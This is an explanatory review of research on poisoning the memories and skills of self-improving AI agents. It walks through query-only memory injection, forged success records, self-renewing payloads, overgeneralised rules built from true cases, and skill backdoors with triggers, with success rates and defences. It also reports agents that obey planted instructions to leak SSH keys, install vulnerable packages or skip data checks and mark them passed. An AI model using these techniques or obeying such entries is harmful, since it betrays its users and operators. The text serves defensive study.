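### How an agent learns from outcomes

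An agent can improve without any change to its model's weights. It does a task, records the steps and the result, and looks up the record when a similar task comes along. Many agents also turn their records into something more general. Reflexion writes critiques of its failed attempts, ExpeL extracts rules from past tasks, and Voyager saves working code as reusable skills. Lin and colleagues, in their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, write the process as an update, which in simplified notation is

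θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

θ is the agent's present state, including its memory and skills, and θ′ is its state afterwards. τ is the record of what the agent did, r is the feedback, and f is the learning procedure. The feedback can be a score, a written comment or simply whether the task worked.

Outsiders can't normally change f, but they often have some influence over τ and r. Suppose the shop's agent handles complaints about late parcels and counts a case as solved when the customer says they are satisfied. One customer, whose parcel was a day late, is satisfied only with a full refund. The agent may then save full refunds as the solution for late parcels. That record is true, and the customer didn't need to mention the agent's memory to influence it.

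### MINJA

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user can plant records in an agent's memory just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents whose users all share one memory. Each record holds a question and the reasoning the agent used to answer it. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the three to five records with the most similar questions and uses them as examples.

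The attacker wants the agent to treat questions about one thing as questions about another. In a hospital, for instance, a doctor who asks about patient A's prescriptions would get patient B's. The attacker can't write the agent's reasoning directly, so they have to get the agent to produce reasoning that makes this substitution.

They start with an ordinary question about patient A and add a claim that A's data has moved to B's number. The agent repeats the claim as its first step, looks up B, and saves the question with its reasoning. The attacker then asks again with a slightly shorter version of the claim. This time the agent finds the earlier record, imitates it and fills in the missing part itself. After four or five rounds of shortening, the claim has disappeared from the question, and the memory contains a record of the form

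(question about A, [A's data is under B, steps for looking up B])

The question now looks like one any doctor might ask, so the agent is likely to retrieve this record when a doctor asks something similar.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a medical records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The write rate, here the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the redirected reasoning, averaged 98.2% and was above 95% in all six settings. The later-action rate, counted over all the victims' questions, averaged 76.8%, ranging from 57.0% when the attack swapped patient numbers to 98.9% when it swapped products.

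The design assumes that the user's feedback decides whether the agent saves a record. This offers little protection, because the attacker is the user giving the feedback. In the tests, the shopping agent saved only successful runs, while the other two agents saved everything. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

#### What changed with genuine records in memory

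Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on health records with two smaller models. They used one pair of patients, one question about the length of a hospital stay, and 50 wordings of the false claim. When memory held only the attacker's records, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B.

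They then added six genuine records, two of them about the victim, and the attack's success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. Raising the number of attack questions from two to four made little difference, but having the agent retrieve ten records instead of three raised the rate to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

The agent in this test ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A genuine question about patient A differs less from the doctor's question than one that also mentions patient B's number, so the genuine records took most of the places. With ten places, there was also room for the attacker's records.

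Sunil and colleagues are probably too optimistic in concluding that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital, which may hold millions of records. In their examples, the attacker's saved questions still contained part of the false claim, which made these records lose out to genuine ones. Dong and colleagues kept shortening the questions until that text was gone.

The original tests also used a memory that held other records. The medical agent began with four genuine records and answered 50 questions from other users, none about the victim. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of these questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patient numbers but stayed above 80% for medications and shop products. They suggest that questions about patients are short and similar in structure, so even a question about someone else can displace the attacker's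 record.

The number of genuine records that resemble the victim's question therefore seems to matter more than the size of the memory. A patient whom doctors ask about every day would be fairly well protected, but a new patient might have no genuine records to compete with the attacker's.

### Forged past successes

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) gives the agent records of work that never happened, whereas MINJA gets the agent to do the work that it later remembers. The target was DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a README, a file that explains how to use a piece of software, with a block of code in it. When the agent reads the file, it runs the code, which builds a memory store of 100 ordinary records and ten poisoned ones.

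The poisoned records describe harmful shortcuts as solutions that worked, with tags such as "validated" and "safe". In one record, the shortcut is to skip a data check and mark it as passed. In another, it is to send the whole dataset to an outside server for cleaning.

Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. Of the 48 records it retrieved, 23 (48%) were poisoned, although only 9% of its stored records were. One reason is that the agent combined the top results from a keyword search and a search by meaning, so a poisoned record had to rank high in only one of them. The researchers also wrote both the records and the requests, which may have made the two more alike than they would be in practice.

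They measured only what the agent retrieved, not whether it then took the shortcuts. The attack also needs an agent that runs code it finds in a document, and an attacker who can rely on that could do plenty of damage immediately. The false precedents that Dash and colleagues tested are a more practical version, because they are plain text that the agent saves by itself.

### Entries that cause themselves to be saved again

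A planted record can disappear as new ones arrive. Some agents keep only the most recent part of their history, known as a sliding window, and drop the oldest text when the window is full. Others keep everything but retrieve only what seems relevant. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) designed payloads to survive in both kinds of memory.

With both kinds of memory, the agent first reads the payload on a web page during a normal task. If the memory is a sliding window, the payload includes an instruction to revisit the page before doing anything else, so that each visit adds a new copy to the history before the old one drops out. If the memory uses retrieval, the attacker surrounds the instruction with sentences on many common topics, so that some copy is likely to resemble whatever the user asks next.

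The researchers tested agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents first did tasks that led them to the attacker's page, then 20 unrelated tasks. With sliding-window memory, ordinary injections disappeared once the window filled up, but the self-renewing payload remained after every task. With retrieval memory, the attack stored about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious.

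Those 240 copies came from 300 tasks that each led the agent to the attacker's page, and few real agents would visit one page so often. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises the attack for relying on so many visits and points out that simply removing duplicates would defeat it. Copies wrapped in different sentences might get past a check for exact duplicates, but probably not one that compares meanings. The version for sliding windows needed only three visits.

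The attack also succeeded much less often when the agent processed its experience before saving it. Agents that kept their raw history carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later tasks. The rate was about 12% for agents that saved written reflections, and between 3% and 15% for those that refined their experience into lessons. The models sometimes discarded the payload as noise. Yang and colleagues still consider these agents vulnerable, since a command that gets through can become a permanent rule.

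### True cases that become a harmful rule

Reflection can remove an attacker's instruction, but it can also produce a harmful rule from material that contains no instruction. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, short for Obsessive Experience Poisoning, describe an attack that depends on this. The attacker tells the agent about an unusual problem and a solution that really did solve it. In simplified notation, the case has to meet two conditions:

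O(t, s) = true

mean S(t′, m) < ε

O is an objective check that s correctly solves the unusual task t. The method behind the solution is m, and S is 1 if the method works on an ordinary task t′ and 0 if it doesn't. The second line requires the method's average success on ordinary tasks to be below some small number ε, so the method is a bad guide to ordinary tasks even though s is correct.

A correct but odd case rarely leads the agent to the rule the attacker wants, because the agent could draw many other lessons from it. The attacker therefore adds a third part, a description of the disaster that the normal method would have caused. The disaster has to be severe and believable, but nobody can check it against the facts because it never happened.

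Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that an address on a newly built street had to go through three checking services, because the first two had old maps. With only two checks, the customer says, a crate of glassware would have been delivered to a demolition site. The agent may conclude that every address needs three checks, and the shop then pays for the extra checks on every order.

Wang and colleagues tested school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tool-calling tasks. The false rule was meant to cause wrong answers to the mathematics and medical questions, and to waste money through unnecessary calls in the tool-calling tasks. The table compares agents that had learned from ordinary experience with those that had learned from the attacker's cases.

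| Agent | Maths accuracy: ordinary | Maths accuracy: poisoned | Medical accuracy: ordinary | Medical accuracy: poisoned | Steps per tool task: ordinary | Steps per tool task: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 91.4% | 40.3% | 87.1% | 42.9% | 1.18 | 2.87 |
| LangChain memory, GPT-4o | 92.9% | 38.6% | 85.7% | 44.9% | 1.16 | 2.83 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 28.6% | 93.1% | 69.4% | 1.31 | 3.08 |

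Without any memory, the simple agent got 82.6% of the mathematics problems right, so it did far worse with the poisoned experience than with no memory at all. A stronger model didn't reliably help. In mathematics the attack succeeded 30.6% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 59.1% on the more capable GPT-4o, perhaps because better models are better at turning cases into rules and following them. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 lost the most accuracy in mathematics but the least in medicine, where the researchers think it is more cautious.

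With only the problem and its solution, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 14.6% of mathematics problems. Adding the invented disaster raised this to 59.1%. The rule also lasted in the tool tasks, where the attack still succeeded about 72% of the time after 50 further harmless requests.

The attack's main weakness is that agents often reflect on several cases at once, and the attacker's cases had little effect when they were a small part of the batch. Success rose steeply as their share grew and was highest when the batch contained nothing else. A customer who submits one odd story among a day's worth of complaints would probably fail, but would have a better chance with a new agent that has few other users.

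#### Why an auditor misses it

Wang and colleagues compared OEP with four other attacks on the same mathematics problems. One of them, MemoryGraft, changed the agent's answers 52.6% of the time, which fills part of the gap left by its original evaluation. The researchers then had a language model check incoming messages and saved memories for harmful content, false statements and faulty logic.

This auditor cut the success rate of a plain injection from 97.7% to 3.7% and brought MINJA, AgentPoison and MemoryGraft below 15%, but OEP still succeeded 40.3% of the time. The auditor checked the attacker's messages for false or harmful content, and OEP's messages contained little of either. The harmful part is the general rule, which the agent itself writes after the messages have passed inspection. To catch this, an auditor would have to check whether a true statement about one case also holds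 for others, which requires information about those other cases.

Security software can overgeneralise in the same way. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied a defence that learns from attacks and got it to refuse legitimate requests.

### Poisoned tasks that become skills

OEP mostly makes an agent worse at its job. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with a more precise goal. It targets systems that divide learning between two roles, each played by a language model. The solver works through practice tasks. The evolver then reads the solver's records and results, and writes skills for the solver. Practice tasks may come from users or public collections, so an attacker may be able to add some.

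The BadEvolve attack tries to plant a backdoor, so that the agent behaves normally until a task contains a particular trigger. In one test the trigger was an audit reference in a table caption. The attacker takes 20 ordinary tasks and adds to each the same instruction for what to do when the trigger is present. The solver follows the instruction, and the evolver finds the same step repeated across the records and may save it as part of a skill.

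The attack then has to get through four stages, and its success rate is the product

p(induction) × p(activation) × p(following) × p(effect)

Induction means that the evolver writes the rule into a skill. Activation means that the solver loads that skill when the trigger appears. The solver must then follow the rule, and following it must have the intended effect. In one failed attempt, the evolver treated the answer format as fine and wrote skills only about answering correctly. In another, the rule was in a skill, but the solver loaded no skills. In a third, the solver loaded the right skill but left out the extra step.

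The overall success rate doesn't show an attacker or a defender which stage failed. A change that helps at one stage can also do harm at the next. One rewrite raised the induction rate from 40% to 80%, but the solver stopped loading the skill. BadEvolve therefore tests the attack on a copy of the system and measures each stage separately. Over five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites the instruction to improve the stage that is failing. The program discards rewrites that make the results worse and keeps a list of them to avoid repeating them.

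Lin and colleagues tested this on four learning systems and three sets of tasks, with Kimi K2.5 as both solver and evolver. On average, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 79.6% of later tasks that contained the trigger. A concurrent attack that used hand-written tasks, from *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026), averaged 37.6% in the same tests. On tasks without the trigger, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, so a company that tested the new skills on ordinary work would see nothing unusual.

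In most of these tests, the agent still gave the right answer but added something, such as an extra line of text. Making the agent give wrong answers was harder, because the learning process is meant to reward correct ones. In one such test, the trigger made Kimi K2.5 give wrong answers to 80.0% of the questions it would otherwise have got right. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 54.1%.

These rates depend on a large share of the practice tasks being poisoned. The practice sets had only 40 or 50 genuine tasks, so the attacker's 20 made up roughly a third of each set, and success generally rose with the number of poisoned tasks. The attacker also has to get the trigger into a later task. A customer of the shop could put it in an order, but might struggle to supply a third of the agent's practice tasks.

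Unlike OEP's cases, each of BadEvolve's tasks contains an added instruction, which a filter on incoming tasks might notice. The resulting skill is much harder to judge because the evolver puts the rule in its own words as one step of a procedure. In the wrong-answer tests, that step looked like a legitimate part of the solution. Luo, Wang and Shu likewise found that safeguard models and checks on the finished skills gave limited protection against their attack. A reviewer who checks where the skill came from will correctly find that the company's own system wrote it.

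### When a run without errors counts as proof

A task can succeed even if one of its steps is poisoned. Suppose a false record leads the shop's agent to cc an outside address on every order it emails. The glasses still arrive, so the agent counts each order as a success and saves it, including the extra address. After 20 orders, the memory holds 20 successes that all contain the attacker's step, and deleting the original record no longer removes that step.

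Srivastava and He describe this cycle in the agent they attacked. If the agent judges a task successful, it adds the request q and its own reasoning R to the memory M:

M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

The judgement covers only the result, and the formula does not account for whether each step was needed or safe. The researchers did not measure how quickly poisoned records multiply this way. *A-MemGuard*, a paper on defending agent memory, describes the same problem, in which an agent stores a corrupted result as a precedent and then becomes more likely to make similar mistakes.

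Skill-learning systems give repeated success even more weight, because they look for steps that many successful runs share. This helps them resist crude attacks. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) made 36 attempts to poison two such systems, using two earlier attacks that plant openly malicious runs. The systems rejected 24 attempts, learned part of the malicious behaviour in nine, and turned the complete behaviour into a skill in three. None of those three came from PoisonedEvolution, the attack in *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026). That paper claims only that the attack can poison a skill file, not that an agent will later act on it.

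Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker should use runs that really succeeded. They start with a behaviour that is right in some situations and harmful in others, and select runs in which it was right and made a large difference to the output. They attach a note to each run explaining how the behaviour contributed to the success. They take the runs from different categories of task, so that the behaviour is the main thing the runs have in common. The learning system then tends to keep the behaviour and drop the conditions that made it appropriate.

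The shop might, for example, give refunds without a photo of the damage when an item costs less than £5. If an attacker picks successful refunds for cheap glasses, candles and cards, with notes saying that each refund was quick because the agent skipped the photo, the agent may learn to skip the photo for a £400 chandelier.

The researchers report a 95.71% success rate using only runs that had passed verification. But their attacker can choose which past runs the agent learns from and attach notes to them. A customer normally can't do either, so the attack better suits an insider or a company that supplies other firms with records of successful runs.

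Poisoned material can easily enter an agent's skills if the agent writes them without asking anyone. In their survey, Lin and colleagues tried 40 payloads on HERMES's self-improvement process, and all of them persisted. That is a higher rate than Dash and colleagues found for poisoned skills, but the two tests used different payloads and methods, so the rate for a typical attacker is uncertain. HERMES's security scanner blocked only 2.5% of the attacks that went through the self-improvement process.

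## How stored text returns and changes what the agent does

How a stored payload returns to the context depends on the memory system. Agents load stored text in full, search for it, or reach it through links from other entries.

### Memory that loads in every session

The simplest method is to load all the stored text at the start, whatever the user asks. HERMES does this with its memory, and according to *Hidden in Memory*, ChatGPT also places every saved memory in the context.

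Loading everything becomes impractical as the memory grows, so some agents load only an index. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes Claude Code's MEMORY.md file as an index to separate topic files, which Claude opens when it needs the details. If the index exceeds its size limit, Claude Code drops the excess at the next load and tells Claude to rewrite the file. A payload near the top of the index therefore returns every time, while one in a topic file returns only if Claude opens that file. Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a payload can outlast the record of the session that produced it.

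Opening files only on demand gives little protection if the main file tells the agent to read the others. *Bad Memory* tested this with Claude Code and Codex in the workspace of an invented software engineer. The researchers edited a file of coding preferences to include an instruction to install an outdated package with known security holes. That file doesn't load automatically, but the main instruction file tells the agent to consult it. When asked for a routine search algorithm, Claude Code installed the package in all ten trials with Haiku 4.5 and nine of ten with Opus 4.7, and Codex installed it in eight of ten with GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote the instruction into the file themselves because their early attempts to use outside material to make the agents write it did not easily succeed.

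### Search by similarity

Agents with larger stores usually search by embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The program compares the embedding of the user's request, a, with that of each stored entry, b, often by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

To get a · b, the program multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The length of a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program then returns the k entries with the highest scores, known as the top k.

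Suppose a staff member asks the shop's agent which supplier should get the next glassware order. The store holds an honest note that one supplier's last two crates arrived broken, and a planted note that names the same supplier as the one to use for glassware orders. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with three the scores might be:

Question: (2, 1, 2), length 3

Planted note: (4, 0, 3), length 5, score 14 / (3 × 5) ≈ 0.93

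Honest note: (0, 3, 4), length 5, score 11 / (3 × 5) ≈ 0.73

The planted note ranks first because its wording is closer to the question. The honest note would be more useful, but the score measures resemblance, not truth or usefulness. If k is 1, the agent never sees the note about the broken crates.

Attackers can tune text for this kind of search. AgentPoison, the 2024 attack that writes directly to the store, tuned a trigger phrase so that requests containing it would match the planted entries. The attack in *Hidden in Memory* needs no trigger. A model repeatedly rewords the false memory and keeps the version with the highest average similarity to questions the user might ask, provided a judge model rates the meaning as unchanged.

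#### Competition from genuine entries

A planted entry has to compete with genuine ones to be retrieved. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured how much this competition helps the defender. They filled each victim agent's memory with 1,000 genuine entries, including the correct answers to the test questions. When the agent retrieved only one entry, their attack succeeded 34 to 39% of the time, measured from the attacker's text to the agent's later behaviour. When it retrieved five, the attack succeeded 67 to 73% of the time, and retrieving more than five added little. Tripling the store to 3,000 entries still left the rate at 59 to 69%.

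Sunil and colleagues found a much larger effect from just six genuine records, but their attacker had not prepared for competing records, whereas Zang and colleagues' attacker had practised on a store of 1,000 invented entries about the same subject.

Top-k search returns k entries even when nothing in memory is relevant. In *Hidden in Memory*, each store held 40 to 60 entries. False memories about the user's preferences and beliefs came back in 34 to 44% of unrelated conversations when k was 15, but only 3 to 6% when k was 5. False work instructions came back in at least 98% of unrelated tasks even when k was 5. The researchers think this is because requests to an agent resemble work instructions in general. The other entries were memories about the user, so the planted instruction may also have been the closest match to a work request.

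Having a small language model pick the relevant memories reduced the problem on unrelated tasks, where it selected the false work instructions only 13 to 19% of the time. It still selected them at least 94% of the time on related tasks, which are the ones the attacker cares about.

### Links and graphs

Some memory systems also return entries that the search didn't find directly. A-MEM stores each session as a note linked to similar notes, and a search can return a note's neighbours too. Memora extracts short facts from each session and keeps the original session text, called an episode, attached to them. *MemoryDojo* describes an example in which Memora's search found an honest fact but not the poisoned episode, and the fact's link to the episode brought it into the context. In the same way, a harmless note about the shop's delivery days could bring back a whole morning's comments, including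 the planted one.

Storing memory as a graph can also keep a payload from reaching the agent. Graphiti turns sessions into a network of people, things and the relations between them, and returns facts about those relations. In a banking run the researchers inspected, Graphiti stored the payload word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it.

### Five memory systems compared

*MemoryDojo*, the benchmark that compares Mem0 with A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta and Memora, tracks a payload through many later sessions. It consists of 155 runs, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking or Slack messaging. Each task is a new session. Before the task, the memory system selects memories as relevant and gives them to the agent, and afterwards it saves selected information from the session. The researchers normally add the payload to a single tool result in the first session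 and do not intervene again. The payload is designed to make the agent take a specific action in later sessions, such as transferring $10 to the attacker or recommending a certain hotel.

The table covers the 93 runs that stay within one kind of work, with agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The denominator for the retrieval rate and the later-action rate is all later tasks, including those in runs where the system never saved the payload.

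| Memory system | Retrieval rate: untuned | Retrieval rate: tuned | Acted if retrieved: untuned | Acted if retrieved: tuned | Later-action rate per task: untuned | Later-action rate per task: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.84% | 93.37% | 23.39% | 47.13% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 33.43% | 30.61% | 23.21% | 30.41% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
| Letta | 64.88% | 72.21% | 23.59% | 64.06% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
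| Mem0 | 56.70% | 71.65% | 13.93% | 29.33% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 86.18% | 92.81% | 23.65% | 32.07% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

The later-action rate is the product of the other two. For A-MEM with an untuned payload, this is

0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 21.0%

In four of the five systems, the agent acted on 23.2% to 23.7% of the untuned payloads it retrieved, so the large gap between Graphiti and A-MEM comes almost entirely from retrieval. Both systems saved at least part of the payload almost every time, so inspecting only the store would have made them look about equally vulnerable.

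#### The effect of tuning

GPT-5.6 Sol revised the payloads using reports on whether each version had failed at saving, retrieval or action. This tuning raised the later-action rate by less than 2 points on Graphiti and by 31 points on Letta. It helped at every stage on Mem0, while on A-MEM and Letta most of the gain came from agents following the payload more often once they had retrieved it.

Untuned payloads worked more often in the session where the agent first read them than in later tasks, but tuning reversed this in all five systems. On A-MEM, for example, the agent obeyed tuned payloads in 19% of first sessions and 44% of later tasks. A company that tested its agent for prompt injection one session at a time would miss most of the damage from tuned payloads.

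The researchers tried the same tuned payloads on three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the payload in every later task, but the agent acted on it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned the payload in 38% of tasks and the agent acted on it in fewer than 1%, while the share of tasks in which the agent acted on Memora's payload rose to 49%. A ranking of memory systems based on a single model could therefore be misleading, although the agent acted on the payload least often with Graphiti on all four models.

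#### Persistence and propagation

A payload can return because the entry that first held it is still there, which *MemoryDojo* calls persistence. For example, the shop's agent might retrieve the planted note about a supplier. A payload can also return through propagation, when later sessions create new entries that contain it or add it to old ones. The agent might then retrieve its own record of recommending that supplier because of the planted note.

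The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record that each session saves, so reading a payload doesn't by itself create another copy. Payloads still spread to later entries in all five systems. With untuned payloads, 18 to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned memories retrieved at least one of these later entries, usually along with the original. With tuned payloads, the range was 37 to 63%.

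The researchers suggest that several poisoned entries may make an instruction look like an established rule, so the agent is more likely to obey it. The figures fit that idea, but they would look much the same if obedience caused the poisoned entries to spread. When an agent obeys a payload, it leaves a record of doing so, which the memory system may save. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to vary the number of copies while keeping the rest of the memory the same.

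#### Later payloads and longer histories

Memory in those runs was empty when the payload arrived, which favours the attacker. When the researchers planted tuned payloads halfway through a run, Letta's later-action rate fell from 46% to 7%. The rates for A-MEM, Graphiti and Memora fell by fewer percentage points, and Mem0's rose from 21% to 25%.

They also ran a harder test of 31 runs that mixed all four kinds of work. Before each run, they gave the memory system an average of 48 earlier conversations between a user and an assistant, about 500 messages in all. The table compares the results with those from the same 31 task sequences without the earlier conversations.

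| Memory system | Retrieval rate: no history | Retrieval rate: with history | Later-action rate per task: no history | Later-action rate per task: with history | Runs affected: no history | Runs affected: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% | 46.77% | 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% | 25.00% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0.00% | 37.90% | 0.00% |
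| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% | 32.26% | 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% | 60.48% | 45.16% |

Write rates hardly changed, so the protection came after the payload was in storage. On A-MEM and Memora, agents acted on about the same share of retrieved payloads as before, roughly 12%, and the whole decline came from retrieving payloads less often. Letta improved most. It keeps a block of core memory that loads in every session, and without the history, its later-action rate was still around 15% more than 30 tasks after the payload arrived. The researchers think existing memories may have kept the payload out of that block, but they did not test this.

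#### Counting tasks and counting runs

In Memora's results with the history, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 5.32% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.16% of runs. The runs averaged about 22 tasks, so a small chance per task can affect many runs. If every task had the same independent 5.32% chance, the attack would have affected about 59% of runs, given their actual lengths. The observed figure is lower because successes tended to cluster in the same runs.

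Letta shows much stronger clustering in the earlier test with untuned payloads, where the agent acted on the payload in 15.30% of tasks and 16.67% of runs. In most runs the agent never obeyed the payload, but in the rest it did so repeatedly. This pattern would be expected if the agent's behavior depended on whether the payload reached the core block.

The better measure depends on the harm. If the payload asks for a bank transfer, one successful transfer may do the harm, so the share of runs is more useful. If it biases the shop's choice of supplier, the share of tasks gives a better idea of how many orders go to the wrong firm.

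### One text for three stages

An attacker who tunes a payload for retrieval can make the system less likely to save it. Words that match likely questions may displace the false claim, and the model that writes the memory may remove those words. Zang and colleagues measured both problems with four earlier attacks, including the one from *Hidden in Memory*, on four memory systems. Tuning for retrieval lowered the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. When the researchers put the attacker's original text directly into the store, the systems retrieved it 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% after the memory-writing model processed it.

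Their own attack, PipePoison, tunes the text for all three stages together. The attacker runs a local copy of an agent with memory and gives each draft three scores from 0 to 1. The score w shows how well the payload survived writing, and r shows whether the resulting entry was retrieved. The score u compares the agent's behaviour with and without that entry. The program then calculates a loss for each stage:

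Writing: 1 − w

Retrieval: w × (1 − r)

Use: w × r × (1 − u)

The program revises the draft to fix the stage with the largest loss. If w is 0.4, r is 1 and u is 0.2, the losses are 0.6, 0 and 0.32. The program works on writing, even though use has the lowest score, because making a claim more persuasive does little if the agent hasn't saved it properly.

The researchers tested the attack on 300 tasks with GPT-5.4, using 12 combinations of memory system and agent software. When the attacker's local copy matched the victim's system, the payload was written to memory in an average of 76.1% of attempts, and the agent later did what the attacker wanted in an average of 73.4% of all attempts. Nearly every stored payload therefore worked. The best earlier attack produced the later action in 54.3% of attempts, and without any poison the agents did what the attacker wanted 0.35% of the time.

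These rates are much higher than *MemoryDojo*'s partly because the test questions are about the subject the attacker prepared for, while *MemoryDojo* counts every later task. The attacker also benefits from knowing the victim's system. When the agent software, memory system and models all differed from the copies the attacker practised on, the rate was 58 to 64%. Tuning the text for longer made it more specialised, which raised the rate to 91% on a matching system but lowered it to between 46 and 58% on others.

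The attack on the shop would also be harder because the agent reads many comments at once. When the tool returned ten items, only one of them the attacker's, the rate fell to around 50%, mainly because the agent saved the payload less often.

### Why a model acts on a retrieved entry

#### Relevance to the task

Relevance has the best evidence because researchers have varied it directly. *Hidden in Memory* tested six models with false memories already in the context, and half the tests used a request related to the memory. For the unrelated tests of agents, the researchers shuffled the tasks to pair each false memory with a task it had nothing to do with. Agents did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of related tasks and 6 to 17% of unrelated ones. In ordinary conversations, the false memory influenced the model's answers in 42 to 85% of related cases and at most 6% of unrelated ones.

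*MemoryDojo* found the same pattern when its runs mixed different kinds of tasks. Letta returned the payload about equally often in the kind of task the payload targeted (58%) and in other tasks (55%). The agent then acted on it 66% of the time in targeted tasks and 12% of the time in the others. The lower rate in other tasks does little to hinder an attacker who wants to influence the shop's glassware orders, because the note is relevant when the agent handles those orders.

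Relevance may also explain why agents were more vulnerable when doing technical work. In *Hidden in Memory*, agents carried out the attacker's aim in 27 of 30 server administration tasks but only 5 of 54 social media tasks. Data-stealing payloads were among the hardest to get into memory, but once they were stored, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind. The researchers suggest this is because sending files looks like an ordinary step in technical work.

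#### Wording as a user's preference

The same researchers think false memories work best when they look like helpful background about the user, because the model can follow them while appearing to do its job. Models often treated invented health conditions, religious practices or money problems as real limits on what to recommend. Across the six models, invented personal details influenced 40% of responses and invented brand preferences influenced 41.5%, counting both related and unrelated conversations.

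In Xie and colleagues' tests, by contrast, payloads that tried to change the agent's preferences rarely worked. Models may resist text that tells them what to prefer but readily follow text that appears to state the user's preferences. However, the two experiments also differed in their models, tasks and ways of counting. Neither presented the same claim both as a user's preference and as a plain instruction, so this explanation remains a guess.

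*Bad Memory* tested how different models respond to a blunt instruction. The researchers planted a rule to recommend a particular credit card for any question about money. GPT-5.5 followed it in all ten trials, GPT-5.2 in four, Haiku 4.5 in one and Opus 4.7 in none. In one reply, Opus pointed out that the rule contradicted another file's policy of brand neutrality and used the insistent language typical of injections. The researchers caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision.

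#### Repetition and precedent

The evidence on repetition is weaker. In another test, the planted rule told the agent to give every new program code that prints the user's private SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other computers. Haiku 4.5 did this in six of ten first sessions and all ten later ones. The researchers attribute the increase to the agent finding the code in a file from the first session and treating it as normal for the project. That is plausible, but in a separate batch of ten identical first sessions, the agent added the code in eight, so part of the increase may be chance.

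A falling rate can be equally hard to interpret. Haiku installed the outdated package in eight of ten first sessions but in only one later session, because the package was already there.

#### Refusing without removing

A model that rarely saves false instructions may still act on them once they are in its memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the false work instructions, so the full attack succeeded in only 3% of related agent tasks, compared with 60 to 66% for the other four models tested from start to finish. But when the researchers placed such instructions directly in its memory, it acted on them in 60% of related tasks. A company that switched an existing agent to Sonnet would therefore have less protection against entries that an earlier model had already saved.

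A model that ignores a payload also usually leaves it in place. Opus 4.7 never added the key-printing code in *Bad Memory*, but the rule was still in the file after every two-attack test of that kind. Opus tended to flag suspicious rules and leave their removal to the user. This is reasonable caution about editing someone's files, but a weaker model could obey the rules later. Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 more often replaced the rule with a security policy.

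In tests where the outdated package was the only payload, GPT-5.2 never installed it, but it didn't recognise the instruction to install it as an attack either. In one case it copied the requirement from the preferences file into AGENTS.md. The agent opens the preferences file only when needed, whereas Codex loads AGENTS.md at the start of every session.

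## Detecting poisoned text

A model can copy a payload without recognising it, as GPT-5.2 did, so a company may try to catch poisoned text when the agent first reads it. The company can check the text with a separate model, remove anything that looks like a command, or train the agent's own model to ignore commands in outside material.

### Classifiers, filters and training

A classifier decides whether a piece of text contains an injection. The program around the agent can run it on every email, comment or web page and block whatever it flags. Some classifiers are small. PIGuard, for example, has 86 million parameters, so checking every comment with it takes little compute. A company can also use a general language model, known as a guard model, for this job. PromptArmor does this, and the version Dash and colleagues tested used a model with 70 billion parameters. A guard model can capture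 more of a text's meaning, but it takes much more compute per comment.

A filter removes the suspicious part of a text and passes on the rest. CommandSans uses a small model to find and delete instructions meant for an AI system. DataFilter works similarly, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The agent can then still use the legitimate part of a comment, which helps when its job is to read everything customers write. But a filter can delete something it shouldn't, such as a customer's request to pack the glasses upright.

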